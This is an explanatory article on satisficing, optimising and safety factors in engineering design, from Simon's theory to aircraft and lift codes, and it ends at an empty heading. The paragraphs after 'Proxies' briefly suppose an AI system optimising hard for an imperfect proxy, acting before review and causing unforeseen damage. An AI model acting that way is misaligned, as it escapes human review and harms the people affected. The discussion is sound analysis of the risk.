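# Satisficing and safety margins in engineering design

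## What are requirements, objectives and safety margins in a design problem?

Engineering design is the work of choosing the shape, materials and dimensions of something to be built, such as a bridge, a pump or an aircraft wing. Engineers usually start from a list of conditions that the design must meet, such as carrying a given load, fitting a given space and costing no more than a given sum. The list nearly always includes a safety margin, the gap that engineers keep between expected use and the point of failure. Any design that meets the whole list is acceptable, and the search can end there even if a better design exists. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, called this way of choosing satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Its opposite is maximising, or optimising, which means searching for the solution that scores highest on some measure. Minimising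 weight or cost is also optimising.

Do engineers succeed by meeting constraints, or must they push some quantity as far as possible? Could an AI system that solves hard problems also succeed by meeting constraints?

### Choices, requirements and objectives

A design problem begins with the quantities that the designer can choose. Martins and Ning's textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* calls these the design variables, and one complete set of values for them makes one design. The variables must be independent. A rectangular wing has a span b, a chord c (the distance from its front edge to its back edge), an area S = bc and an aspect ratio AR = b²/S, but any two of these fix the other two, so the designer chooses only two. Some variables, such as a wing's span, can take any value within a range. Others are limited to certain values, such as the thicknesses or cross-sections that suppliers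 stock.

A requirement, or constraint, is a condition that a design either meets or fails. Most requirements are inequalities. For example, if c(x) is the strength of a design x, a requirement might be c(x) ≥ 150, and designs with strengths of 149 and 20 both fail it. The designs that meet every requirement make up the feasible set. Adding a requirement can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the set is empty if no design meets every requirement.

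An objective is a quantity for which more is always better, such as a vehicle's range, or less is always better, such as a roof's weight. Martins and Ning want the objective to be a single number that the designer can compute for any design, which makes it always possible to tell which of two designs is better. MIT's course notes *Introduction to Design Optimization* also allow several objectives at once. The search then yields a set of designs that trade one objective against another, such as low mass against low cost, and someone still has to choose one.

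A design problem may have no objective, in which case the engineer only needs to determine whether the feasible set contains any designs and, if so, find one. If there is an objective, the engineer has to find the design in the set that scores best, which is often much harder.

### Four beams

In an invented example, an engineer needs a steel beam to span a four-metre opening. The load bends the beam, and engineers measure this bending effect in kilonewton-metres (kNm). The expected load effect is 100 kNm, roughly what a ten-tonne weight hung from the middle of the span would produce. The supplier has four beams. Each has a mass per metre and a capacity, which is the largest bending effect it can take before it fails.

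The safety factor of a beam is its capacity divided by the load effect it will carry. Engineers also use the term for the minimum ratio that a rule requires, which is 1.5 in this example, so the beam needs a capacity of at least 1.5 × 100 = 150 kNm. Equivalently, the rule lets an engineer count on only two-thirds of each beam's capacity. The utilisation ratio is the load effect divided by this permitted capacity, and a beam fails the requirement if its ratio is above 1.

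| Beam | Capacity (kNm) | Mass (kg/m) | Safety factor | Utilisation ratio | Meets the required factor of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 25 | 0.9 | 1.67 | No |
| B | 120 | 31 | 1.2 | 1.25 | No |
| C | 150 | 36 | 1.5 | 1.00 | Yes, exactly |
| D | 210 | 46 | 2.1 | 0.71 | Yes |

Beam A would fail under the expected load. Beam B would hold it with 20 kNm to spare, but its safety factor is below the required minimum. A required factor such as 1.5 allows for a load heavier than expected or steel weaker than its rated strength. Only beams C and D meet the requirement, so they form the feasible set.

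An engineer who minimises weight chooses C, the lightest acceptable beam. An engineer who satisfices chooses whichever of C and D she checks first. If the catalogue runs from light to heavy, she rejects A and B and accepts C, so finding C in the finished building is poor evidence of which method the engineer used. If the catalogue runs from heavy to light, she accepts D, which adds 10 kg of steel per metre, or 40 kg over the opening. The satisficer's result therefore depends on the order of search, unlike the minimiser's.

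The minimiser also relies heavily on the requirement. Without it, minimising mass would lead her to choose A, which fails, or no beam at all if she could choose any size.

Mass need not be an objective, either. The engineer could add a limit of 40 kg/m to the list, and then only C passes. A limit of 50 lets D back in, and a limit of 35 empties the feasible set. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) describes the same move for production plans. The planner requires a pay-off above some given amount instead of seeking the highest one, and this requirement becomes one more inequality. Once a plan satisfies it, the planner need not find out whether a better plan exists. Simon thought this good enough for practical purposes as long as the planner could set the minimum "reasonably", but the method depends heavily on that condition. A mass limit of exactly 36 kg/m selects the same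 beam as minimising does, but an engineer could only know to set it there if she already knew what the lightest acceptable beam weighed.

### Stopping rules and threshold goals

The word "satisficing" covers two different ideas, both of which appear in Simon's paper. One is a stopping rule, under which the designer takes the first acceptable design and stops searching. The other is a threshold goal, under which outcomes are only satisfactory or unsatisfactory. With a threshold goal, exceeding the standard gains nothing, so beam D, with its 60 kNm of additional capacity, is worth exactly as much as beam C.

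In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) illustrates stopping rules with a diner who walks along a cafeteria line looking for a nutritious and reasonably tasty meal. A satisficing diner takes the first adequate dish. An optimising diner continues to the end of the line, or until time runs out, and then takes the best dish she has seen. They may choose the same dish for different reasons. Schmidtz also distinguishes satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants. Someone who would be satisfied only by becoming a millionaire by thirty can still be a satisficer, as can an engineer who requires a safety factor of 10.

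Schmidtz distinguishes the satisficer from an optimiser who counts the cost of looking further. This optimiser stops when P × U − C falls below zero, where P is the chance of finding something better, U is what finding it would be worth and C is the cost of looking further. Suppose the engineer has beam D and is deciding whether to ask a second supplier for something like beam C. Steel costs €2 a kilogram, so the lighter beam would save €80. She puts the chance that the supplier has one at one half, and the enquiry would take €60 of her time. Since 0.5 × 80 − 60 is negative, the cost-counting optimiser keeps beam D. The satisficer also keeps it, without estimating anything, because it is acceptable. If the building needs 200 such beams, the possible saving is €16,000 and the cost-counting optimiser makes the enquiry. The satisficer still keeps beam D, unless she decides to raise her standard.

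In the conventional design process that Martins and Ning describe, engineers analyse a design, judge whether it is good enough, and change it if it is not. That judgement acts as a kind of stopping rule. If engineers use a rigorous optimisation algorithm instead, the process ends only at a design that no other design "close by" can beat, though a better one may exist further away.

The strictest definition of the threshold goal comes from philosophy. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, considers situations in which the chooser knows every option and how they rank, as the engineer does with her table of beams. She has nothing left to search for, so she doesn't need a stopping rule. On Tucker's definition, people in this position satisfice only if they knowingly take less than the best because they want the good only up to a certain degree, and want it purely for its own sake.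 An engineer who passes over D because it is heavier is not satisficing in this sense, because she would like more strength but has a competing reason to accept less. Tucker calls this motivated submaximisation. He finds that writers who set out to defend satisficing almost always defend motivated submaximisation instead, and that nobody has yet produced a good argument for or against the strict kind.

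His distinction makes it harder to use engineers as proof that threshold goals are common. Most engineers would probably take the extra 60 kNm if it added no mass or cost, so they may be content with 150 kNm because more would be heavier and more expensive.

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed both ideas, mostly for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and finds out about each one only by trying it. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), the learner tries options at random until the average reward of at least one exceeds an aspiration level, the standard that counts as good enough, and then stops exploring. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) sets a threshold that the average reward should exceed and a second threshold for how confident the learner must be that its choice exceeds the first.

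The beams show why the second threshold matters. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the true load effect will exceed 150 kNm, and a one in a million chance that it will exceed 210 kNm. A designer who cares only whether the beam holds, and not about its mass or cost, has a simple threshold goal. This designer still prefers D to C, and would prefer a 400 kNm beam to either, because each increase in strength makes the beam slightly more likely to hold. The designer is therefore maximising the probability of meeting the threshold. If the designer decides in advance that a 999 in 1,000 chance of holding is enough, C is acceptable.

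A stopping rule fails when no option meets the standard. If the engineer had demanded a safety factor of 2.5, no beam in the catalogue would have passed and the rule would never have ended her search. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a learning algorithm, whose exploration does not settle when the satisfaction level is set too high.

The two ideas also lead to different behavior when search becomes fast. An engineer who stops at D because looking further takes time has no reason to stop once a computer can check ten thousand beams in a second, but one who sees no value in exceeding the standard still does. Whether satisficing in engineering would carry over to an AI system that can search far more than any design office therefore depends on which reason the typical engineer has for stopping.

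### Proxies

Engineers can optimise only what they can compute, which is often a proxy, or stand-in, for what they want. Computed drag at one speed is a proxy for how good a wing is, and mass is a proxy for the cost of a beam. Mass is a decent proxy, but it leaves out factors such as availability. If the supplier has beam D in stock but must order beam C from abroad, D may be cheaper even though it is heavier.

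Martins and Ning treat a badly chosen objective as a common mistake in design optimisation. A sensible-sounding objective, such as minimising a vehicle's weight, can produce a vehicle that costs too much to manufacture. They also warn that an optimisation algorithm tends to exploit any weakness in how the designer has stated the problem, giving "the right answer to the wrong question". If the designer minimises a structure's weight without setting a lower limit on thickness, the algorithm will arrive at parts with negative thickness, because these have negative weight in the calculation.

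Requirements, like objectives, are proxies. A safety factor of 1.5, for example, is a proxy for a building that does not collapse. To meet a requirement, a designer only has to bring the proxy to a set level, usually one where engineers have some experience of how well the proxy matches the purpose. An objective has no such level, so a thorough search will take the design to wherever the proxy scores highest, and engineers may have no experience there. The risk is small with four beams to choose from, but millions of candidate designs will include some that score well without serving the purpose, and a better search is more likely to find them.

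A negative thickness does no harm, because an engineer sees it in the output and adds the missing limit. Martins and Ning expect such corrections, since they think a first formulation is unlikely to give a valid and practical design. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, worry that an AI system may act on its solution before anyone has reviewed it, or produce a solution whose faults no reviewer can see. If such a system optimizes hard for an imperfect proxy, it may do damage that its designers did not foresee, and the damage may be greater the better the system is at searching.

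This explains the interest in systems that would aim for enough. A threshold goal alone does not guarantee restraint, because even the most extreme design available meets a condition like "at least 150 kNm". Partly for this reason, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives AI agents a target range. In the beam example, a range of 150 to 180 kNm would rule out beam D.

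## What did Simon say about how designers search?

Simon thought people accept a good-enough option because they usually can't find the best one. He developed the idea in papers from 1955 and 1956, then applied it to engineers and architects in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996), first published in 1969.

### Aspiration levels

The economic theory that Simon attacked assumes that a person knows every option and its consequences and can rank all the outcomes. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complicated choices, and he looked for simpler procedures that they could carry out. In one of his examples, an owner selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon called this boundary the owner's aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

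Simon's two-valued scale rates offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though any sensible owner prefers $25,000. Simon's answer was that offers often arrive one at a time, so an owner who refuses $16,000 may never see $25,000. He added that the scale could be an approximation for someone to whom extra money matters less and less.

Simon estimated how much work this simplification saves by trying it on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Simon looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and tried another move if a reply spoiled it. He examined fewer than 100 sequences in each position. This was a rough trial by one person, but it shows why finding a good move takes much less work than finding the best one.

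The aspiration level can also change, rising when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falling when she doesn't. The engineer who demanded a safety factor of 2.5 from a catalogue that had no such beam eventually lowers her demand to 2 and takes beam D. When the level rises, fewer options pass, so the choice among them is less arbitrary. But a designer can only adjust standards that are hers to set. If a building code requires a factor of 1.5, she can't lower it to 1.4, however badly the search is going.

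A person who finds no satisfactory option can lower their standards or look for more options, and Simon called people who tend to keep looking "persistent". He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. Many didn't accept the choices he offered as the only ones and tried to invent safer ones. Designers can do this more easily than house sellers because they can draw a new option.

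In his 1956 paper Simon asked how little calculation an organism needs to survive. He imagined an animal that needs only food and lives on a bare surface with a few scattered heaps of it. The animal can see a short distance, and it wanders at random until it sees a heap, then goes there and eats. If the heaps are close enough together for it to find one before it starves, it never needs to work out the best route. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but generally do not optimise. But the animal's success depends as much on its surroundings as on its method, and it would starve using the same method where food is scarcer.

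### Generating and testing designs

In his book's chapter on design, Simon claims that traditional engineering methods use inequalities much more than maxima and minima. Engineers can use figures of merit to judge that one design is better than another, but seldom to judge that a design is the best. His example is root-locus methods, which engineers use to design control systems such as autopilots. The engineer plots how the system's behaviour changes as she turns up a setting, and chooses a value at which unwanted oscillations die away fast enough. Simon bases his claim on his general knowledge of the profession and this one example, so it needs support from field studies of what engineers do.

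Simon describes design as a cycle of generating and testing. The designer produces a candidate, checks it against the requirements and, if it fails, produces another. One cycle can sit inside another. An architect might generate the outline and windows of a building and then test whether the necessary rooms fit inside, or arrange the rooms first and then test whether they give the building an acceptable shape. Both methods can produce acceptable buildings, but the buildings will probably look different, just as the satisficing engineer's choice between beams C and D depended on the order of the catalogue. Simon considered such differences a matter of style and doubted that one could always call one result better than the other.

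Designers would waste most of their time if they generated and tested every candidate in full detail. Simon illustrated how to avoid this with a method for locating highways that Marvin Manheim, an engineer at MIT, had developed. An engineer using this method first looks for broad bands of land that seem likely to contain a good route, then picks locations within the promising bands, and draws up detailed designs for only some of these locations. At each level, she estimates what the finished highway would cost if she pursued the plan, and weighs this against the cost of further design work.

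In an invented example, an engineer has a complete route through a valley that would cost $42 million. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that a band along a nearby ridge contains a route costing $39 million, and a proper study of the ridge would cost $500,000. The study would save her 0.1 × $3 million = $300,000 on average, less than the study's cost, so she stops and accepts the valley route. If the study cost $200,000, she would study the ridge next. Simon pointed out that the engineer can use the same estimates to decide both where to search and when to stop. He considered it a serious weakness of the method that she has to supply the probabilities herself.

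### The haystack

Simon argued that if someone searches a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, the time she needs depends on how common such needles are and hardly at all on the size of the stack. If she wants the sharpest needle, she has to search the whole stack, because she can't tell which one is sharpest until she has seen them all.

If 1 needle in 100 is sharp enough and she draws them at random, she will need 1/0.01 = 100 draws on average to find one. The exact average is 99 in a stack of 10,000 needles, because she doesn't put the blunt ones back, and almost exactly 100 in a stack of a million. To be sure of finding the sharpest needle, she has to draw all 10,000 in the smaller stack or all million in the larger. Half of the searches for a sharp enough needle end within 69 draws, but about one in twenty takes more than 300.

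A higher standard lengthens the search. If only 1 needle in 1,000 will do, a designer should expect to draw 1,000. Whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the result, and for many kinds of quality the improvement slows down quickly. Suppose that an engineer is choosing among pump designs whose efficiencies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2 percentage points. On average, the best of 100 random designs will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean (75.0% efficiency), the best of 1,000 about 3.2 (76.5%), and the best of a million about 4.9 (79.7%).

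Checking 900 more designs after the first 100 therefore gains about 1.5 points. Checking another 999,000 gains about 3.2 points, so each of those checks gains, on average, roughly one five-hundredth as much as each of the 900 did.

The engineer could instead set a required efficiency and take the first design that meets it:

| Share of designs that pass | Required efficiency | Expected number of checks | Average efficiency of the accepted design | Average best of that many designs |
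|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74.7% | 100 | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 76.2% | 1,000 | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 79.5% | 1,000,000 | 79.9% | 79.7% |

The satisficer does slightly better than an engineer who decides in advance to check 100 designs and keep the best, although she also checks 100 on average. She stops early when she is lucky and continues when she isn't. But she could only set her requirement at 74.7% if she knew roughly how the efficiencies were distributed, and someone new to pumps wouldn't know this.

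The diminishing returns also depend on the scores following a bell curve. If 1 design in 100 scored above 10 on some measure and 1 in 10,000 scored above 100, and the pattern continued, the best score would grow with the square root of the number of designs checked. Searching a hundred times as many designs would then give a result ten times as good, and an engineer who stopped early would miss much better designs. The calculation also assumes random draws, whereas designers usually learn from one candidate where to look for the next.

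### Simon's concession

Simon thought people satisfice because of their limits, not because good enough is better than best. In the same chapter he writes that "no one in his right mind will satisfice if he can equally well optimize". His theory therefore supports satisficing as a stopping rule, but not the idea that people want only a certain amount of what is good.

The words "equally well" imply several conditions, one of which is that the designer has a method that can find the best design. Simon's example is a salesman who wants the shortest route through a number of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need nearly two years. Methods that avoid checking every route have since done far better, and mathematicians have proved which route is shortest for a case with 85,900 points. A limit that justified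 satisficing in one decade may therefore no longer apply in a later one.

There may also be no best design to find, however much computing power is available. Simon considered choices with several pay-offs and no common scale, such as two jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. The chooser can set a minimum for each and accept any job that meets them all, but "the best job" has no meaning until she decides how much climate is worth in money. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes a practical case he met in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together and constantly disagreed about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the return from the last dollar spent on each, but nobody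 could measure those returns. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space, and the recreation administrator saw it as a place where adults helped children to play.

The designer must also be able to optimise the real problem, not just a model of it. In the lecture, Simon says that decision makers can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. He had taken the first approach himself when he worked with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on factories that face uncertain demand. They assumed that costs were quadratic, so that, for example, doubling a shortfall in stock would quadruple its cost. This assumption makes the best production rule a simple linear formula, and the planner needs only the average of her sales forecasts. But a quadratic curve only approximates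 a real factory's costs, so Simon described the resulting plan as optimal in the simplified world and at best satisfactory in the real one.

Similarly, an engineer who uses software to minimise a wing's computed drag at one speed gets the best wing according to the model. A colleague who tests six shapes in a wind tunnel and accepts the first that meets the requirements might end up with a better one, depending on how much the model leaves out.

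### Is satisficing just maximising with search costs counted?

Many economists accepted that people stop searching early but still explained it as maximisation. The American economist George Stigler published the best-known version of this explanation in 1961, using the example of someone buying a second-hand car. Like the cost-counting optimiser that Schmidtz describes, the buyer stops when another look is no longer worth its cost. On this view, satisficing is the best choice once search costs are counted. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics describes Simon's own idea in much the same way, as using rules of thumb to save on the cost of collecting information.

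There is some mathematical support for this reply. In *Satisficing*, the economist Roy Radner describes a searcher who knows the distribution of what she might find and pays a fixed cost for each look. Her best policy is to set an aspiration level and stop at the first option that reaches it. She should set the level so that the average gain from one more look equals its cost.

Suppose that each point of efficiency is worth €10,000 over the life of the pump. If checking a design costs €68, the engineer should accept the first one above 74.7% efficiency. The threshold rises to 76.2% if a check costs €5.50, and to 79.5% if it costs less than half a cent. To an observer she would seem to be satisficing, although she is maximising.

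Simon had proved a similar result himself. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, he worked out the best acceptance price for the owner of the house, although in his lecture he dated the proof to 1956. On any day, the owner should refuse every offer below the price she would expect to get by waiting and choosing well on later days. She can calculate that price by working backward from the last day.

Suppose she gets one offer a day, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell by the last day. On the last day she will accept any offer, and will get $15,000 on average. The day before, she should therefore accept only offers above $15,000. She has an even chance of getting one, at an average of $17,500, and otherwise she can expect $15,000 on the last day. With two offers left she can therefore expect $16,250 on average, so one day earlier she should accept only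 offers above that amount. With three offers still to come, she should accept only offers above about $16,950.

Simon replied to the economists that this calculation needs information people don't have. The owner must know the distribution of offers on every later day, and a searcher in Stigler's theory must estimate what further search would cost and bring. Simon thought people make do with "a more bumbling kind of rationality". The owner starts with a high price, watches what offers come in, and adjusts the price up or down without calculating probabilities. Simon granted in the lecture that the adjusted price might, in the long run, match the best choice with search costs counted. He cared more that his theory showed how someone could reach a decision with little information and a reasonable amount of calculation. In another paper, he called behaviour "substantively rational" if it suits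 a person's goals in the given conditions, and used "procedural rationality" for the quality of the process that leads to a decision. Stigler's theory is about substantive rationality, and Simon's is mainly about procedural rationality.

Radner adds two difficulties for the economists' version. The first is that the best search policy sometimes can't be expressed as an aspiration level. Suppose that an engineer buys alloy samples from an unknown supplier. If it is supplier X, every sample scores 1. If it is supplier Y, half score 2 and half score 10. Each test costs the equivalent of 1 point. If her first sample scores 1, the supplier is X and she should stop. If it scores 2, the supplier is Y, and she should continue because another test gains her 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 points on average. She should therefore accept a 1 but reject a 2, and no minimum standard gives that result.

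The other difficulty is that choosing the best way to search also takes effort, so the maximiser must decide how much effort to spend on that choice, and so on. Radner concludes that at some level it no longer makes sense to assume that people search optimally.

Maximising and satisficing theories predict different behaviour when the stakes change suddenly, as in the order for 200 beams, at least until experience changes the satisficer's standard. The difference between them therefore matters even to an economist who only wants a theory to predict what people do. Milton Friedman, whom Simon quotes on this point, held that a theory is realistic enough if its predictions are good enough for the purpose. Simon remarked that economists who insist that businessmen maximise are satisficers when they judge their own theories.

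Historians and theorists still disagree about how to fit Simon into economics. *Simplifying Herbert Simon* (Sent, 2005) describes attempts to use Simon, a critic of mainstream economics, to strengthen it. Velupillai (2010) argues, contrary to the economists' reply, that satisficing is the more general theory and that the orthodox account covers only choices made all at once.

In most cases, Simon's account fits design better than the economists' account does. Someone selling a house can learn what similar houses sold for, but an engineer seldom knows the distribution of designs that nobody has drawn yet. The economists' account fits better where engineers have a lot of experience. Manheim's highway method compares the cost of design work with the expected saving, as Stigler's buyer does, and Simon used it as a model of how designers can search.

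### When the standard keeps rising

If Simon's aspiration level could only rise, satisficing would turn into maximising. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate designs in random order. She accepts the first satisfactory one, sets her standard just above it and continues, raising the standard again each time a design passes. Each step is satisficing, but she can stop only when she runs out of designs, and she will then have the best of the 1,000. She will have found a new best design only about seven times, or about 14 times with a million designs. After the first 1,000, the chance that the next design beats all the earlier ones is 1 in 1,001.

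If the standard can fall as well as rise, it settles where the engineer finds acceptable designs with an amount of effort she considers reasonable. Suppose she is willing to search for about a day. If she can check 100 pump designs in that time, her standard will settle near 74.7%. If software lets her check a million, it will settle near 79.5%, just below the average best of a million. Her attitude to effort is the same in both cases, but with the software she does nearly as well as someone trying to find the best. The house owner's price rises in the same way when waiting costs her nothing. If no offer can exceed $20,000 and 100 offers are still to come, she should refuse anything below about $19,800. This is a reason to doubt that an adjustable standard would restrain an AI system that can search with little effort.

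A rising standard doesn't always lead to the maximum, though. Radner analyses a manager who works to improve some measure of performance, stops when it is satisfactory, and starts again when it has slipped by a set amount. If performance reaches 100 and the manager tolerates a slip of 5, she starts again when it falls to 95 and stops when it is at 100 or more. If it reaches 102 before she stops, 102 becomes the new target. Her target never falls, and Radner proves that in favourable conditions performance improves without limit in the long run.

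The satisficing manager still improves performance more slowly than she could. If performance rises by 2 units a day while she works on it and falls by 1 while she rests, and she works on it 40% of the time, it will grow by an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 units a day. It would grow by 2 if she never rested. But resting gives her time for other activities, and Radner considers neglect of those the main drawback of searching.

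A requirement that someone else sets does not change in this way. If a rule requires a safety factor of 1.5, faster software lets the engineer find a passing beam sooner, but the required factor stays at 1.5 until the people responsible for the rule change it.

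## How does a safety factor work, and how do codes set it?

Government agencies and committees of engineers set most required safety factors and publish them in design codes. Some codes have the force of law, and others bind a designer only because a contract or a regulator refers to them. A code also has to define the load and strength used in the ratio, because the same factor can be strict or lenient depending on those definitions.

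### From expected load to test

Engineers who design aircraft and spacecraft start from the limit load. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines this as the largest load, or combination of loads, that a structure may experience in service under all expected operating conditions. Multiplying it by the safety factor gives the ultimate load, which the structure must carry without breaking. For airliners, section 25.303 in Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. The European rules use the same number. According to *Ultimate Load*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the structure must hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds.

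Suppose that a fitting in a wing has a limit load of 200 kilonewtons (kN), so its ultimate load is 200 × 1.5 = 300 kN. The engineer then needs the strength of the metal. She doesn't use the average strength, because half of all samples would be weaker. She uses an "allowable", a value that nearly all samples exceed. For the strictest kind, at least 99% of the material should be stronger. Suppose that the fitting can carry 330 kN on this basis. NASA's standard expresses the result as a margin of safety:

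margin of safety = allowable load / (limit load × safety factor) − 1

The fitting's margin is 330/300 − 1 = 0.10. As NASA uses the term, margin covers only the strength beyond what the rule requires, so a margin of zero is acceptable and a negative margin is not. In the earlier example, the margins were −0.2 for beam B, 0 for beam C and 0.4 for beam D.

Metal usually bends permanently before it breaks, so the engineer also has to check that the limit load leaves no harmful permanent deformation.

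The last step is a test. If the fitting belonged to a spacecraft, NASA's factor of 1.4 would apply, and the ultimate load would be 280 kN. One way is to build a second, identical fitting, load it to 280 kN and never fly it. The other way is to test the fitting that will fly, but only to 1.2 times the limit load, or 240 kN. The engineer must then design it not to start deforming permanently below 1.25 times the limit load, or 250 kN, or the test could damage it. Testing the flight fitting saves the cost of a second one, but doesn't show whether the design would hold 280 kN.

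### The origins of 1.5 and 1.4

The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 came from experience rather than theory. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces it through US military practice. In the early 1920s the factor was nominally 2, and designers' load assumptions varied by aircraft type. The US Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal requirement in 1934. By then, engineers had noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were flying safely.

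Zipay and colleagues reject some engineers' belief that the factor of 1.5 came from a common aluminium alloy, which breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads before it began using that alloy, and the ratio for other aircraft materials of the period ranged from 1.25 for spruce in compression to 1.85 for one type of aluminium sheet.

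The factor of 1.4 came from a study for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed space plane that the US Air Force planned but never flew. The engineers wanted to save weight in its large booster rockets. They used a factor of 1.4 against breaking and 1.1 against permanent deformation, but NASA's programmes later accepted the 1.4 without the 1.1. In the 1990s a group of structural engineers from all the NASA centres wrote a common standard by consensus judgement. Engineers from the crewed and robotic programmes agreed on 1.4 for metal structures, because a lower factor would have saved little weight for the added risk. The current standard generally does not distinguish between crewed and robotic missions.

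Zipay and colleagues use a formula from a study of aluminium aeroplanes built between 1930 and 1950 to estimate how much weight a lower safety factor saves. In the formula, structural weight is proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604, so reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of the structural weight, and reducing it to 1.25 saves about 10.5%.

Zipay and colleagues also use a simple calculation to show the effect on risk. They assume that loads follow a bell curve centred on zero, that the limit load lies three standard deviations out, and that every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. With a factor of 1.5, a load must reach 4.5 standard deviations to break the structure, and the probability of this is about 3.4 in a million. With a factor of 1.4, the load must reach 4.2 standard deviations, and the probability is about 13 in a million. The lighter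 structure, designed with the factor of 1.4, is therefore roughly four times as likely to meet a load it can't carry. Many other things affect reliability, so they use this calculation only to show how sensitive reliability is to the factor.

Codes set different factors for materials and uses with different uncertainties. A review that Schmid co-wrote for the US Air Force traces a factor of 1.25 for missiles. NASA requires 2.0 for safety-critical composite parts at joints and changes of thickness, where stresses are hard to calculate. Glass always contains small cracks, which can grow under load in moist conditions. NASA requires a factor of 3.0 for tested glass on robotic spacecraft, and allows unpressurised glass to go untested if its factor is 5.0.

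### Lift ropes

Passenger lifts have much higher safety factors than aircraft. Elevator World's *Suspension Means for Lifts* reports that the European lift standard EN 81-20 requires a factor of at least 12 for suspension ropes, or at least 16 if the lift hangs from only two ropes.

Much of this factor allows for wear, because a rope's wires are damaged slightly each time it bends around a pulley. A companion standard therefore makes the required factor depend on how many pulleys the rope passes and on the shape of the groove in the drive wheel. Mellor, in *Lift system calculations in EN 81-50*, works through a lift with a 1,250 kg car and a rated load of 1,000 kg. The groove counts as five pulleys and the car has two more, and for these seven the formula requires a factor of 16. Five ropes, each with a breaking load of 43 kN, give a factor of 19. Four would give only about 15, so the designer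 needs five and ends up well above the minimum. A groove in unhardened metal could count as about 15 pulleys, which would raise the required factor to 23.

The required safety factor can also rise with speed. For personnel hoists on building sites, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Helicopters, Hoists, Elevators, and Conveyors* (2022) requires a rope safety factor of 7.60 at 50 feet per minute, rising to 10.70 at 600 feet per minute. The operator must also replace a hoisting rope that has too many broken wires or whose outer wires have lost more than a third of their diameter.

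In US mines, the required safety factor for ropes on one type of hoist falls with depth. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the factor is 7.0 − 0.001L for a rope L feet long, up to 3,000 feet, and 4 for longer ropes. In a deep shaft, the rope's own weight makes up more of the load, and engineers know that weight accurately. A factor of 7 would also require a much heavier rope, which would have to support its own extra weight.

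A lift rope with a safety factor of 12 is not eight times as safe as an aircraft wing with a factor of 1.5, because the two factors are measured against different loads. The wing's factor is applied to its limit load, which already includes the worst manoeuvre or gust that engineers expect in service. The rope's factor compares the strength of a new rope with the force in it when the car stands still, so it has to cover starting, stopping and years of bending.

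The lift standard bases that force on a full car at the lowest landing. In *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes*, Shen, Shen and colleagues point out that this is not always the worst case, because in some lifts the ropes slant more as the car rises, which increases the force in them. If a rope with a factor of 13 hangs vertically at the lowest landing and slants by 30 degrees at the highest, its factor falls to 13 × cos 30° ≈ 11.3. The lift still meets the rule, even though the factor at the highest landing is below the required 12. Shen and colleagues propose measuring the force at the "worst position" instead.

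### The reliability index

Strength and load both vary, and a ratio of two numbers doesn't say how much. Let R be the strength of a design and S the load on it, and suppose that both follow bell curves and vary independently. The design fails if R − S is below zero. The mean of R − S is the mean strength minus the mean load. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances, because either quantity can make the gap smaller. The reliability index β is the mean gap divided by its standard deviation:

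β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ_strength² + σ_load²)

If β is 3, the design fails only when the gap falls at least three standard deviations (σ) below its mean, and a table of the bell curve gives the probability of that happening.

Two designs each have a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, so both have a safety factor of 2. In the first, the standard deviations are 20 for strength and 15 for load. The standard deviation of the gap is √(400 + 225) = 25, so β = 100/25 = 4, and the failure probability is about 0.00003, or 1 in 32,000. In the second, the standard deviations are 30 for strength and 40 for load. The standard deviation of the gap is √(900 + 1,600) = 50, so β = 100/50 = 2, and the failure probability is about 0.02, or 1 in 44. The second design is about 700 times as likely to fail.

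To make the second design as reliable as the first, the engineer needs a mean strength of 300, a factor of 3. But stronger parts usually vary more in absolute terms. If the standard deviation of strength stays at 15% of the mean, she needs about 377, a factor of almost 4.

This difference shows up more clearly under real codes than in the example, because codes seldom compare average strength with average load. Suppose a code compares the strength that 95% of parts exceed with the load that only 5% of loads exceed. The first design then has a factor of 167/125 ≈ 1.3 and the second a factor of 151/166 ≈ 0.9, so the second fails the check even if the code requires only 1.0.

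### Load and resistance factors

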